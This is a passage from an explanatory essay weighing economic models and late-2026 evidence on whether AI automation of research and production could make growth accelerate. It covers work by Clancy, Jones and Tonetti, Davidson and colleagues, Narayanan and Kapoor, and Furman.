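Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, explains these results with a simpler model in *What if we could automate invention?* Technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as much inventors' work as the last. Robots do all the inventing. A richer economy can build more robots, so their number also rises with each step. If the first step takes 100 years, the rest depend on how many robots each step adds:

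| Robots after each step, compared with before | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 100 years | 20 years | 4 years | 10 months |
| 4 times as many | 100 years | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as many | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 1.5 times as many | 100 years | 133 years | 178 years | 237 years |

Invention accelerates if the number of robots more than doubles with each step, and slows down if it doesn't. Clancy's main example uses 10, an illustrative number not based on data.

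The acceleration disappears if people still have to do some of the tasks. Suppose machines take over 2.3% of the research tasks people still do each year, while the population grows by 0.7%. The number of people available for each remaining task then grows by about 3% a year and doubles every 23 years, whether machines are doing 1% of the tasks or 99%. If machines took over 9.3% of the remaining tasks each year instead, the number would double every seven years, but the doubling time still wouldn't get any shorter as machines took over more tasks.

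Clancy thinks this may explain why computers have taken over so many research tasks since the 1950s without making the economy grow faster. But steady growth depends on machines taking over the same share of the remaining tasks each year. If better AI raised that share every year, growth would accelerate long before machines could do every task.

Aghion and colleagues see other obstacles to faster growth, even with full automation. Good ideas might be running out. An AI could escape the burden of knowledge by knowing far more than any person, but that wouldn't increase the number of good ideas left to find. If inventions come very fast, companies could also have less reason to use them. A company that spends three years bringing a machine-designed engine to market may earn nothing if a better design appears three months later.

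### Jones and Tonetti's simulated future

Charles Jones later worked with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, to quantify the weak links. Their preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), first estimates how many tasks machines had taken over in American business. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in an industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

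They concluded that machines improve at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. So growth comes mainly from handing more tasks to machines. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, the economy would have lost about 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more workers and equipment can't explain.

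Next, they asked how much richer the country would be if machines could do certain tasks without limit. That depends on the share of GDP that goes to those tasks now and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. This table applies their formula to three cases:

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
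|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Thinking work, a third of GDP | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The choice hardly matters if machines take over only software, but if they take over 95% of tasks, it determines whether people become somewhat richer or vastly richer. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do that much, so the right elasticity is uncertain. Like the two-task table, these figures assume that people don't move to the remaining work.

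In the full simulation, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks and help find more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving at the same pace as in private business since 1950. Growth per person then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

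In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential task. The American economy has grown much more slowly than 4.2% per person since 2020, when the simulation starts, so it is not on this path so far, though it could move onto a similar one later.

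The slow version is probably less reliable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If machines really took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines over people could be as small as 0.1. The slow version is also close to explosive growth, because the feedback between ideas, machines and output has a strength of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. In the fast version, the strength is 2.06.

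Their simulations also show how little we can learn about the distant future from today's growth. They ran the slow version under three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth looks the same in all three for the first 75 years, but eventually ranges from explosive to almost none.

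### Loops that are too weak alone

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because machines may take over tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously people take weak links.

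Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present the most developed opposing model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration covered only AI research. Their model adds two more feedback loops. Progress in one field can speed up research in another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

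Suppose software research has a feedback of 0.8, so on its own it would gradually slow down. Better software also leads to better chips, which speed up software research and add 0.15. The extra income pays for more chips and researchers, which adds another 0.1. These add up to 1.05, just above the threshold, although no single loop reaches it. Each doubling of the technology then takes about 3% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the explosion is about 29 years away, so passing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast.

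Davidson and colleagues find much faster growth. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, if machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other kinds of research, output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as machines keep taking over tasks fast enough.

That condition is the main point of disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, and there is little evidence about it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. The six years also start only once machines do all software research, and people were still directing that research at Anthropic in October 2026.

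Automating production may raise economic growth more than automating invention. In a review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise greatly if machines did all the work of production, but might not if they did only research. Today a company that builds a second factory needs a second workforce. If robots could build and run a factory that made a complete copy of itself every year, output could double every year without any new inventions, until land or raw materials ran short.

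*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. It concludes that most of them probably wouldn't prevent such growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen.

### How quickly companies change

In all these models, companies use a new machine as soon as it is worth using. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people, companies and laws change slowly, and that this limits the speed of adoption. They expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades.

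Their main example is electricity. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electric motors did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Managers and workers also had to learn to run such a factory.

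Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander argues that many professionals started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to change anything. AI could also do some of the adapting itself. A capable AI could rewrite a company's software, train its staff and plan the new layout, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. And a new company that used AI from the start would have no old habits to change, so it could take customers from slower rivals.

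These are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, especially in office work. They are weaker where adoption requires new buildings, a regulator's permission or patients' trust. By mid-2026 businesses were adopting AI rapidly, but most still used it lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

### The record in late 2026

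So far, AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the investment goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, he puts the gain at about 0.6%.

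These figures come from a Federal Reserve model that, as Furman notes in *What If?*, tends to show small responses and may understate the real ones. The figures also leave out any gain from using AI. Spending the same money on American-made warehouses would have raised GDP in the same way. The estimates therefore show very little about whether faster invention leads to faster growth.

Evidence about productivity is more relevant. Furman sees signs that AI is raising it, but calls them "debatable and not large". 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman said in July that American output per hour had grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, and that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total. Output per hour rose by about 14% over the whole period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of that rise. Furman's best guess was that productivity growth would rise from 1.5%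 a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Economists disagree about whether AI explains the recent rise in productivity growth. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the benefits of AI started to arrive in 2025, when productivity growth roughly doubled. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the improvement probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

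CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* casts doubt on whether technology improved much. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.07% after adjusting for companies working their existing staff and equipment harder. A single year of this measure is unreliable, but the figure doesn't support the idea that AI had already made the economy much more efficient.

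Executives report much the same. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% of the companies reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year. They may be wrong, but their expectations matter because they decide how much AI their companies buy.

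### Why small effects don't settle it

Companies often become less productive while they learn to use a new technology. Suppose 100 people make 100 machines a month, and the company hires five more to work out how to use AI. Output per person falls by about 5%. If the 105 people later make 120 machines a month, output per person ends up 14% higher than at the start. Economists call this dip and recovery a J-curve. Furman thinks some companies are still in the dip, most have not seriously started, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. If that 10% had raised output per person by 20% and the rest had gained nothing, the average gain would be 2%.

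Like AI research effort before parity, AI's contribution to economic growth could be rising fast while still too small to notice. If it were 0.1 percentage points this year and doubled every year, it would be 0.8 points in the fourth year and 12.8 in the eighth. Ordinary booms and recessions could hide the increase in the first few years. The growth figures so far would look much the same whether the contribution was doubling every year or staying at 0.1 points.

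The history of computers is better evidence for weak links. According to Aghion and colleagues, calculation became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate and may have slowed. But those computers could do only a limited range of tasks, and AI can already do many more. The comparison would be less useful if machines took over most of the remaining work.

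### What would move first

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order in which a technology as widely useful as electricity affects the economy. The technology gets better and cheaper, then companies invest in it and adopt it widely, and only then do productivity and employment change measurably. AI has become much better and cheaper, and companies have invested a great deal in data centres. Next, ordinary companies should start using it more intensively, as measured by the share of working hours or tasks that involve AI rather than by how many companies have tried it.

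If that use makes companies more efficient, total factor productivity should rise soon afterwards, first in the industries that use AI most. A productivity rise in software alone would be weak evidence of faster growth to come, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Productivity rises in construction, health care and transport would be much stronger evidence, because these industries are large and people still do much of the work. If machines were close to doing nearly everything, workers' share of national income should also start to fall sharply.

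GDP is a poor early signal of whether AI is raising productivity. Data centre construction can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive. In Furman's simulations, the end of the building boom and the loss of the share price gains would lower GDP by about as much as the boom and the gains had raised it. That fall could hide a real improvement in productivity.
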